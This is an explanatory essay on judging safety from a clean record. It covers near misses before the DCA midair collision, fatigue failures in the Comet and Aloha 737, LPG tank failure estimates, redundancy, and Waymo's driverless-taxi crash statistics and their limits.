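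NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the investigators' full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. It describes a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area in 2013. Afterwards, a working group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years but recalled getting no explanation for why the FAA did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused, saying hotspots were for traffic on the ground.

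The FAA also had software that searched radar data for risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 near the airport, but the FAA's reviewers, who were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as near midair collisions. Some staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist, who waited until she retired to speak, described events that had gone unreported even though reporting was mandatory.

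The Army's own record contained no near misses at the airport. Military helicopters made 79% of helicopter flights on nearby routes in the 13 months to the end of January 2025, but the Army did not monitor flight data from its Black Hawks for safety. Defence Department policy required a monitoring programme, but nobody had funded one. Helicopter operators also mostly did not know when their aircraft set off an airliner's collision alert, because the alert sounds only in aircraft that carry the system.

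We can estimate the Army's detection probability, d, from its clean record. At the average rate in the radar data, there were about 360 passes within 500 feet during the period the Army's database covers. Even if Army helicopters were involved in only a tenth of them, that would be about 36 passes. Since none were reported, the upper bound on d is 3/36, or about 8%.

With flight-data monitoring, the Army could also have seen how often its crews flew too high. Of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The NTSB has recommended that the Army start this monitoring, and that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and tell the operators involved. The FAA closed this part of Route 4 in March 2025, but Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open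 recommendations*, said in July 2026 that many of the serious safety gaps remained.

### What near misses add to the statistics

Treating thousands of near misses without a collision as successful trials gives no tighter an upper bound on the collision rate than the length of time without a collision does.

The airport had no collisions between a helicopter and an airliner in the 39 months from October 2021 to December 2024. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 3/39 collisions a month, or one every 13 months. Counting the 15,214 encounters within the wider limits instead gives a bound of 3/15,214 collisions per encounter. Multiplying this by the 390 encounters a month gives the same bound of one collision every 13 months. The 85 closer encounters also give this result. The number of encounters makes no difference because N encounters in T months give a bound of 3/N per encounter and a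 rate of N/T encounters a month, and the product is always 3/T.

Near misses provide more information when analysts know how close each one was. The radar data for Routes 1 and 4 contain 4,067 passes within 1,000 feet but only 348 within 500 feet, so halving the distance reduced the number by a factor of 11.7. Suppose that each further halving has the same effect, and that a jet and a helicopter touch when their centres are about 62 feet apart. Three halvings bring the distance from 500 feet to about 62 and reduce the rate by a factor of about 1,600. The 5.6 passes a month within 500 feet then imply one collision about every 24 years.

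In 24 years, the airport would handle about 7 million airline take-offs and landings. The world average is one fatal accident from any cause per 5.6 million flights, so this hazard alone would have added about 80% of that average risk to flights at the airport. The radar data run to February 2025 and so include the accident, but one more pass would hardly change the counts. The FAA could have made a similar estimate earlier, because it already had the data.

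The weak point is the assumption that the number keeps falling at the same pace below 500 feet. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, offers a more general way to extend the curve. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), a study of road traffic, describes two common methods. An analyst can keep only the closest encounter in each period, or keep every encounter closer than a chosen threshold. For the second method, let y be how many feet inside the threshold an encounter comes. The chance that it comes at least that far inside is

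(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) uses a formula of this kind to estimate the chance of a head-on crash from the gaps that overtaking drivers leave.

With a threshold of 1,000 feet, many such curves match the two radar counts exactly. A curve with ξ = −0.2 implies a collision every ten months, while one with ξ = −0.3 implies a collision every 440 years. The airport's collision-free record makes the first figure very implausible, so the record and the near misses are more useful together than separately. An analyst who had the distance of every pass could narrow the range further, but the estimate would still be sensitive to the threshold, and encounters that influence one another would need separate treatment.

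Since the 1980s, designers of collision-avoidance systems have also used radar data to build statistical models of how aircraft move when they are close together, and then simulated many encounters (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). The simulations can include pilots' reactions, but the results depend on how realistic the model is.

### Do near misses and collisions have the same causes?

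Precursors, such as near misses, are lesser events that could have become the failure in question. They are poor evidence about accidents if accidents have different causes. The Washington radar counts, for example, do not show whether the pilots could see each other. A helicopter crew who watch a jet and deliberately pass 900 feet behind it are in little danger, but a collision is much more likely if they are watching the wrong aircraft. If most of the recorded passes were deliberate, we can learn little about crews watching the wrong aircraft from the way the number of passes falls with distance.

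The earlier reports suggest that the incidents and the collision had overlapping causes. Pilots and controllers had described helicopters above their altitude limits, missed or unclear radio messages, and one controller doing two jobs, all of which played a part in the collision. Some reports also concerned approaches to runway 33.

Hindsight makes this overlap look more impressive than it is. Pilots filed 16,116 reports about the airport with their airlines between February 2020 and October 2024, and only 85 were about close calls with helicopters. After almost any accident, investigators could probably find some earlier reports that resembled it. The warning from the airport's controllers is better evidence than a match found afterwards, because they identified this danger, and the stretch of river where it was worst, years before the accident.

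The overlap in causes is evidence that the route was dangerous, but it is not enough to estimate a collision rate. To do that, an analyst would have to separate the passes in which the crews had seen each other from those in which they had not, and extend the curve for each group. Radar does not show whether the crews had seen each other, so the analyst would need radio recordings and the pilots' own reports.

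## Tests and the physics of failure

Engineers understand how metal breaks far better than anyone understands why a helicopter crew watches the wrong jet. For many parts, they know the *physics of failure*, the physical mechanism behind a failure, well enough to predict when the part will fail. This knowledge can justify confidence that the record alone could not, and it can also show that a long record without failures is weak evidence of reliability.

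Engineers built high-pressure steam boilers before they understood how such boilers fail. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes how designers and operators learned mostly from accidents for decades, when catastrophic explosions were far more common than they are today.

### How a fatigue crack grows

Metal can break under a load well below its strength if the load comes and goes often enough, which engineers call fatigue. Cabin pressure stretches an airliner's fuselage as the plane climbs, and the fuselage relaxes as the plane descends, so each flight is one cycle. The stress is highest where the shape changes abruptly, such as at a rivet hole or the corner of a window. After enough cycles, a tiny crack forms there, unless a manufacturing flaw has already left one. Each further cycle lengthens the crack slightly. When the crack reaches a critical length, the metal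 ahead of it can no longer resist the load and the part breaks.

Engineers can predict this growth from the stress intensity at the tip of the crack, which is

K = Yσ√(πa),

where σ is the stress, a is the length of the crack and Y depends on the shape of the part. The part breaks when K reaches the fracture toughness of the material. Until then, the growth in each cycle is roughly proportional to a power of the change in K during the cycle. For many metals that power is between 2 and 4. If it is 4, growth per cycle is proportional to a², so a crack that is twice as long grows four times as fast.

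In an example from ESIS, the European Structural Integrity Society, a part without cracks has an expected life of 6,000 hours. Inspectors may miss a crack of 1.5 mm, and a crack becomes critical at 3 mm. A crack takes 2,800 hours to grow from one length to the other. An American military rule reproduced by EMILSPEC requires repeat inspections at intervals of no more than half this time, here 1,400 hours. Any crack that reaches 1.5 mm between two inspections will then go through two more before it becomes critical. If each of these independently has a 90% chance of finding the crack, both will miss it 1% of the time.

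The same part's record would support much less. By the rule of three, 2,800 hours without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 930 hours. At that rate, the part would have a 78% chance of failing in the next 1,400 hours. An inspector who knows that the part has no crack longer than 1.5 mm can be confident that it will last those hours, because even a crack of that length would take twice as long to become critical.

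This confidence depends on how small a crack inspectors can reliably find. Fohrman, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Damage Tolerance Analysis with Method-Specific Probability of Detection Data*, show that the assumed size of the undetected flaw largely determines when inspections must begin. They suggest judging an inspection plan by its total chance of finding a crack, so that an airline could use a cheaper, less sensitive method if it inspected more often.

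It also depends on the crack growing as predicted. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of a handbook for designers of military aircraft, explains that the period of safe crack growth must exceed the inspection interval because analysis and laboratory tests may not account for everything that happens in service. In one of its examples, inspections are 10,000 flight hours apart, and a crack that inspectors miss must not become critical within 20,000 hours.

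### Young fleets

A fatigue crack takes time to grow, so a young fleet can have a clean record however short the life of its parts. Statisticians often write the chance that a part survives to age t as

e^(−(t/η)^β).

Here η is the age by which 63% of the parts have failed, and β describes how strongly failures concentrate late in life. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant. If n machines all reach age t without a failure, setting n(t/η)^β equal to 3 gives a 95% lower bound on η of t(n/3)^(1/β).

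The table applies this to two fleets from an earlier example, each with 1,000 machine-years and no failures.

| How the parts fail | Life supported by 1,000 machines run for 1 year | Life supported by 100 machines run for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate (β = 1) | 333 years | 333 years |
| By wearing out (β = 4) | 4.3 years | 24 years |

An assessor who wrongly assumed a constant failure rate would claim nearly 80 times the life that the younger fleet's record supports. The assessor couldn't detect the mistake from the record, because it contains no failures from which to estimate β. That estimate has to come from knowledge of the failure mechanism, or from tests that run parts until they break.

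### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. It flew at about twice the height of other airliners, with a pressure difference across the cabin wall about 50% greater than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland tested the cabin thoroughly because it was working outside previous experience. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, but de Havilland tested its cabin to twice the working pressure. The company, the Air Registration Board and other experts believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

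In the summer of 1953, de Havilland also tested for fatigue directly. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the company put the fuselage section from the earlier pressure tests through another 16,000 cycles of working pressure before the section cracked at the corner of a window. The Comet's planned life was 10,000 flights, so the result seemed reassuring.

On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. De Havilland modified the fleet to address every cause its engineers could imagine, but they did not consider fatigue of the cabin. Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing all 21 on board.

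Investigators then put a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The cabin failed at the corner of a window after about 3,060 cycles, 1,230 of them real flights. The wreckage from Elba showed signs of fatigue at a similar window. Investigators could recover little wreckage from Naples, so they could say only that the same explanation appeared to fit.

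De Havilland's fatigue test misled its engineers because the specimen had earlier been overloaded to twice the working pressure. The overload permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which made it more resistant to fatigue. No production Comet had been overloaded in this way. The engineers had also calculated only an average stress near the corners, which was less than half the strength of the metal. The stress at the corners themselves was much higher. Since 1956, British rules have required fatigue tests to use a cabin that has not already been used in strength tests.

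Even an unspoiled specimen would have shown the life of only one cabin. The third Comet lasted more than three times as many cycles as the one lost near Naples, so an estimate based on testing it alone would have been far too long for the weakest aircraft in the fleet.

An earlier accident may have been a warning. In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, and the Indian inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it. That is still the official cause, though the FAA includes this Comet among those with windows vulnerable to fatigue. The record before the Elba crash contained no accidents attributed to fatigue.

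### Aloha Airlines flight 243

By the 1980s, engineers understood fatigue well and aircraft had inspection programmes to control it. Yet on 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept overboard and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains how the fuselage joints failed on early 737s. Glue carried the pressure load across the joints between overlapping panels, but it was hard to apply properly, and some areas bonded badly or not at all. Moisture got in and corrosion spread the damage. The rivets then had to carry the load, and the shape of their holes concentrated the stress at a thin edge. Small cracks grew at many neighbouring holes and suddenly joined up.

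This undermined the reasoning behind the inspections, because if cracks at neighbouring holes join, a fuselage can go from several small cracks to one critical crack without the long period of growth on which an inspection interval depends. Boeing's design also relied on metal straps to stop a tear, so that a flap of skin would open and release the pressure safely. Mechanics would notice such damage, so the special inspection programme for older aircraft left out this part of the skin. Several tests and the fleet's history had seemed to support the assumption that the skin would fail this way. The section that tore off was more than five times as long as the design should have allowed. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a NASA document, gives the intended limit as about 40 inches and notes that the original analysis did not consider cracks at many sites.

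The maintenance schedule counted flight hours, but fatigue in a fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights. Boeing recommended a major inspection every 20,000 hours, and Aloha's interval was 15,000. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each, and Aloha's fleet accumulated flights at about twice the rate Boeing had assumed. Aloha's planes therefore made about 50% more flights between inspections than Boeing's schedule assumed, even though the interval was 25% shorter in hours.

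In 1974, Boeing told airlines to look for fatigue cracks in the joints, before anyone had seen one in service. By 1987, cracks had appeared at four locations. The FAA made inspections compulsory at only two of them, partly because its statistics suggested that cracks were most likely there. The Aloha fuselage failed at another location, where the joint had the same design but no cracks had been reported. The failure mechanism gave engineers reason to suspect every joint of this kind, including those with no recorded cracks.

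The knowledge was useless without good inspections. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the airline's maintenance programme failing to detect the damage. Inspectors afterwards found tiny cracks in nearly half of Boeing's ageing 737s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Airlines Flight 811*.

### Steel pressure vessels

Tanks of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a fuel for heating and transport, have both a very large service record and a detailed physical model. O'Donnell, Phillips and Winter (2004), in *A New Estimate of the Likelihood of Spontaneous Catastrophic Failure*, used both to study how a manufacturing flaw can suddenly break a tank open in normal operation. BP funded and contributed to the work.

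About 50 million tanks were in service in 2000. If their number had grown steadily from zero over 30 years, they had accumulated some 750 million vessel-years. The researchers searched ten accident databases containing roughly 20,000 separate events and found four possible cases. They rejected all four as poor matches because of corrosion, excessive pressure or unusual operating conditions. The bounds below are based on their regional figures, which give a slightly smaller total.

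| | Small tanks | Large tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel-years observed | 680 million | 3.4 million |
| Clear failures of this kind | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 1 in 230 million vessel-years | 1 in 1.1 million vessel-years |
| Estimate from fracture mechanics | about 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million or less |

The researchers calculated the last row separately. They simulated flaws of different sizes in steel of varying toughness and checked whether each flaw would reach its critical size. They also simulated the proof test that every tank undergoes before service. In this test, engineers fill the tank with water at, for example, 1.4 times its design pressure. In 10 million simulations for a large tank in Scotland, about 7,000 flaws would have caused a failure in service. All but 58 would also have caused the tank to fail the proof test, so it would never have entered service.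 The overload also leaves the metal around surviving flaws in compression, which reduced the number of failures to five.

Overloading misled the Comet's designers because only the test specimen received it. Every LPG tank receives it, so here the protection is real.

The model matters most for large tanks, whose own record can only support a rate nine times as high. It also helps with the problem of young fleets. The tanks stand still under a fairly steady load, so fatigue is negligible, and clean LPG does not corrode them from inside. The researchers therefore had a physical reason to think that old tanks are no more likely than new ones to fail in this way.

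The record also provides a check on the model. The researchers took their flaw sizes from thick-walled vessels that the British nuclear industry had examined, and flaws in LPG tanks may differ. But if the true failure rate of small tanks were ten times the model's estimate, the chance of no failures in 680 million vessel-years would have been only about 0.1%. For large tanks, the same error would have left a 3% chance of no failures. These figures assume that any failure would have been recorded in one of the databases, none of which is claimed to be complete. The researchers think such a dramatic event would probably have been reported, though they can't rule out an early failure that wasn't.

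The estimates exclude bursts caused by fire, impact and external corrosion. Raising the pressure to the level at which the safety valve opens increases the calculated failure rate about a hundredfold, and cooling a tank to −40°C increases it about tenfold. The researchers had only anecdotal evidence that these conditions are rare enough to ignore.

A service record covers a whole class of tanks, but an engineer often has to judge a particular one. Smith, in *An Analysis of a 100 te Storage Vessel*, recommends fracture mechanics for this. He calculated that in one large tank a crack through the steel plate could grow to about 84 mm at operating pressure before the tank burst. A crack would usually penetrate the wall well before then, so the tank should leak first and give its operators some warning. This conclusion applies to tanks heated after welding to relieve stress. O'Donnell and colleagues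 believe most LPG tanks have not had this treatment, so Smith's result may not apply to them.

### Bird strikes and backups

Tests are less conclusive when engineers understand the part but cannot be sure what will hit it. In a bird-strike test, they run a jet engine on a stand, fire dead birds into it and check that it keeps working or shuts down safely. They have to choose the size, number and speed of the birds, and an engine that passes can still be vulnerable to larger ones. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of a 20 lb swan flying into an engine built to cope with birds of less than 4 lb.

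Testing one engine also reveals little about how often several will fail together. To estimate this, engineers often multiply the parts' failure probabilities, as in the earlier example of two programs. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, this gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both will fail. Tests could support the 1 in 10,000 figure but not the 1 in 100 million, so multiplication is one way for manufacturers to claim reliability far beyond what they can test.

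The result is very sensitive to shared causes. If 1% of each part's failures come from something that disables both, the chance of losing both rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in a million. Shared causes will more than double the calculated risk unless they account for no more than about 1 in 10,000 of each part's failures. By the rule of three, showing from experience that the fraction is this low would take about 30,000 failures, none of them shared.

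Downer describes several shared causes that engineers had missed or underestimated:

- In 1982, ash from a volcano stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered this so unlikely that pilots learned to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash.
- In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems.
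- On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed because the same maintenance staff had left the seals out of the oil lines on all of them.

Using different designs for the backups helps if the danger is a design flaw, but engines of different designs can still take in the same volcanic ash. Aircraft can also use different methods to measure the same thing, such as air pressure, radar and satellite signals for altitude. Even then, one storm or power failure might affect more than one system.

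Extra parts can also add danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster from an explosion or the loss of all engines is 2.8%. With four, it is 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but Boeing has made a similar argument for giving the 777 two engines.

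Redundancy is still useful despite these objections, because having more than one engine protects against ordinary faults in any of them. The 747 lost all power only because something affected every engine at once. But the low probability calculated by multiplication is only as reliable as the engineers' list of shared causes, and they can't use physics to guarantee that the list is complete.

### Why software is different

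Software fails when particular inputs trigger a design fault, as happened with the Therac-25. Butler and Finelli point out that these faults are present from the start and that software does not wear out.

Software does not fail simply because it is old, but it also lacks the warning that wear can provide. A 2 mm crack is closer to causing a failure than a 1.5 mm crack, and an inspector can measure the difference. A program with a hidden fault may give correct answers until it receives an input that triggers the fault. There is no gradual deterioration to measure, and so no basis for setting an inspection interval.

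Software also has no general equivalent of the proof test. A steel tank that survives 1.4 times its design pressure will normally survive the design pressure too, because a lower pressure puts less stress on the same flaws. Software inputs can't be ordered from easy to hard in this way. The program in the earlier example ran for four years without trouble and then failed on 29 February.

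## Driverless taxis: an AI system with a measurable record

A driverless taxi depends on software, so no inspector can measure how close it is to failing. Its driving record is easier to measure because crashes are distinct events, miles are a natural unit of exposure, and American regulators require companies to report crashes.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has the longest public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million *rider-only miles*, meaning miles with no human driver behind the wheel. They drove about 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

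### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
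| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo counts a crash whoever caused it, and whether the injured person was in its car, in another vehicle or on foot.

The differences are too large to be due to chance. The taxis had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the upper bound on their crash rate, at 95% confidence, is one per 35 million miles. Human drivers would have had about one per 4.7 million miles.

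Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but these records differ greatly in strength as evidence. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the same miles in Los Angeles, so the chance of their having none would have been below 1 in 10,000. That chance would have been about 3% in Austin and 15% in Atlanta, so the Atlanta record alone is weak evidence that Waymo prevents serious injuries there.

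### How Waymo makes the comparison

The method comes from a peer-reviewed study that Kusano and other Waymo researchers published in 2025. The study covered the first 56.7 million rider-only miles, and Waymo has since applied the same method to each new total.

Data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires from every company that operates driverless cars. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven little.

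Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so the researchers weight the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose that people have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.8. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.2. The researchers can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars drive more at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and makes Waymo look worse than it should.

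NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. They make no correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, because they have no good estimate of how many go unreported.

The 95% confidence intervals treat crashes as independent events that occur at a constant rate. People have driven so many miles that nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's data. But the intervals account only for chance, so a mistake in the benchmark would shift the result without widening them.

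### Outside checks

In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper reported in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that several independent researchers were unconvinced. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on slow city streets. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data.

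Six months later, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) published a more independent analysis, *Rise of the machines*, covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. For 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes, the answer was yes or possibly. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

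They did not weight the human benchmark by location or correct it for unreported crashes, so it is much lower than Waymo's. For San Francisco, their benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's adjusted benchmark is 6.71. They also left out Waymo's minor crashes. Overall, they still found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, so the large reduction doesn't depend on Waymo's adjustments.

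The check is not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo and Waymo's website lists the institute's chief research officer among its research partners. The judgements about what people would report are subjective. Also, about 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so Liu's objection still has some merit.

Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries, because they have no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as crashes with injuries.

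Zipper also reports an objection by Missy Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, and she thinks nobody can judge the cars' safety without knowing how much help they get. The record measures the software and the remote staff together, so it might not hold with fewer staff per car.

### Why the record supports less about deaths

At least three people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo car:

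- In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that a passenger in another car died.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. The car had slowed to 8 mph before turning, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another vehicle then ran over the motorcyclist and drove away, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
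- In August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian in Dallas and threw him against the side of an empty Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, gives Waymo's account that its car had slowed to about 5 mph by then.

Nobody has blamed Waymo for any of these crashes, but leaving them out for that reason would bias the comparison unless one also left out crashes in which somebody else hit a human driver.

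In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. Waymo's total reached that distance in July 2026, but its cars had already been in two fatal crashes. With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 580 million miles, and with three, to about 710 million.

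Dividing miles by deaths gives a very unstable answer when there have been only two deaths. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had a higher death rate than American drivers, who have about one death per 80 million miles. Waymo then had two deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million. By June 2026 it still had two deaths but had driven 271 million miles, or one death per 136 million, which made it look much safer than the average driver.

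Deaths per mile are also a misleading measure for a small fleet. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. Together they have one death per 200 miles. If only one of them belongs to the fleet, the fleet has one death per 100 miles, even though the other car has the same record. A fairer comparison counts the vehicles involved in fatal crashes, both in the fleet and among the cars it is compared with.

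In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by the end of June 2026, but they were in two. The chance of two or fewer would have been about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. This is some evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human-driven vehicles, but the benchmark is not adjusted to the streets where Waymo drives most.

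We can't assume that deaths fell as much as serious injuries did. If fatal crashes had also fallen by 95%, we would expect Waymo to have had about 0.3 of them, and the chance of two or more would have been only 4%. Deaths may have fallen less because a careful car avoids causing crashes but can do little when a speeding driver hits it from behind. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

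### Thousands of cars with the same software

In January 2026, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated that 3,067 vehicles used Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. If Waymo's software handles the rule about stopped school buses wrongly, every car may make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding doesn't prevent other drivers from following the rule.

Texas officials said that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025, but another car passed a bus on 12 January, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB found that a remote worker in Michigan had answered "No" to a prompt from the car, and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were extended. Another incident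 followed on 14 January.

The 12 January incident does not appear in the table of crashes because no crash occurred. The 19 earlier cases may have shared a single fault, and were not independent failures. Each was a chance to discover that fault, and if any one of them had gone badly, a child could have died.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed another weakness shared across Waymo's fleet. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped where they were, blocking major intersections. Waymo had to suspend its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The fleet had driven more than 127 million miles by then, but the relevant exposure was the number of large power cuts it had been through, which was probably very small.

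Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had a more dangerous failure in April 2026. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that its cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. Two months earlier, the company had announced over 118 million driverless miles.

A common-cause failure could also change the crash record quickly. If one bad software update or network failure caused ten serious crashes in an afternoon, Waymo's total would rise from three to thirteen.

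### Software updates

Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software because smaller samples have less statistical power. It says it tests every new version before release. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a new version could be much more dangerous than the last.

The time needed to rebuild the record after a reset depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. To show that a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, they would need to drive about 14 million miles without one, which takes less than four weeks. For fatal crashes, at the IIHS rate, they would need about 136 million miles, or roughly eight months. Waymo could therefore report serious injuries separately for each major version if each lasted a month or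 more, but it could not do the same for deaths.

The published totals allow a rough count of serious crashes since the start of 2026. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven about 171 million miles with 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, or 35 fewer, which implies that it had had three. Six months and 100 million miles later, the total was still three, while human drivers would have had about 20 more. The miles since the start of 2026 are therefore almost as strong evidence as the full record, with an upper bound of one serious crash per 33 million miles. However, Waymo leaves out crashes for which it has not yet obtained a police report, so recent months may look safer than they were.

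The RAND calculation also assumes a constant rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that cars change while the miles accumulate. They suggest the rate might stay steady anyway, because a simple safety system, such as one that brings the car to a halt, could prevent most accidents even as the main driving software changes. But it would not necessarily catch the new mistakes that an update introduces.

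They also consider much stricter targets, such as one death per 10 billion miles, which is about a hundred times safer than human drivers. To show from its record alone that it meets this target, Waymo would need to drive at its present pace for more than 140 years without a death.

### New cities

Waymo had opened its service in ten American cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). Waymo's published record covers only five areas, and Dallas is not one of them. The totals will exclude both the fatal crash in Dallas and the miles driven there unless Waymo adds the city.

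Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all five areas, with reductions from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, which is some evidence about how they would do in a sixth. For an observer with no initial view, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives an 86% chance of success in the next city after five successes out of five. That estimate applies only if the next city resembles the first five, and a city with heavy snow would not, since none of the five gets much.

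Miles driven in other cities help only up to a point in judging how safe the taxis are in a new one, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues showed with their example of winter and summer driving. Driving in the new city is usually the fastest way to find out. For serious crashes, Waymo needs a few million miles in a dangerous city and tens of millions in a safer one.

### What the crash reports leave out

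The detection probability for a Waymo crash that injures someone is likely close to 1. Companies must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys. Waymo's cars also record their surroundings with many sensors, and NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look incomplete.

The counting rules still leave out some harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI found the crash in Waymo's reports to NHTSA. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, so it leaves this one out.

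That rule is reasonable because police records also leave out human-driven vehicles that weren't touched. But it favors driverless cars if they are more likely than human drivers to stop in dangerous places. A better comparison would need an estimate of how often human drivers cause crashes between other vehicles.

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and NHTSA does not require the others to report their mileage. Understanding AI notes that Tesla removes the description of what happened from its reports, and that China publishes no crash data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS head David Harkey says the American system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

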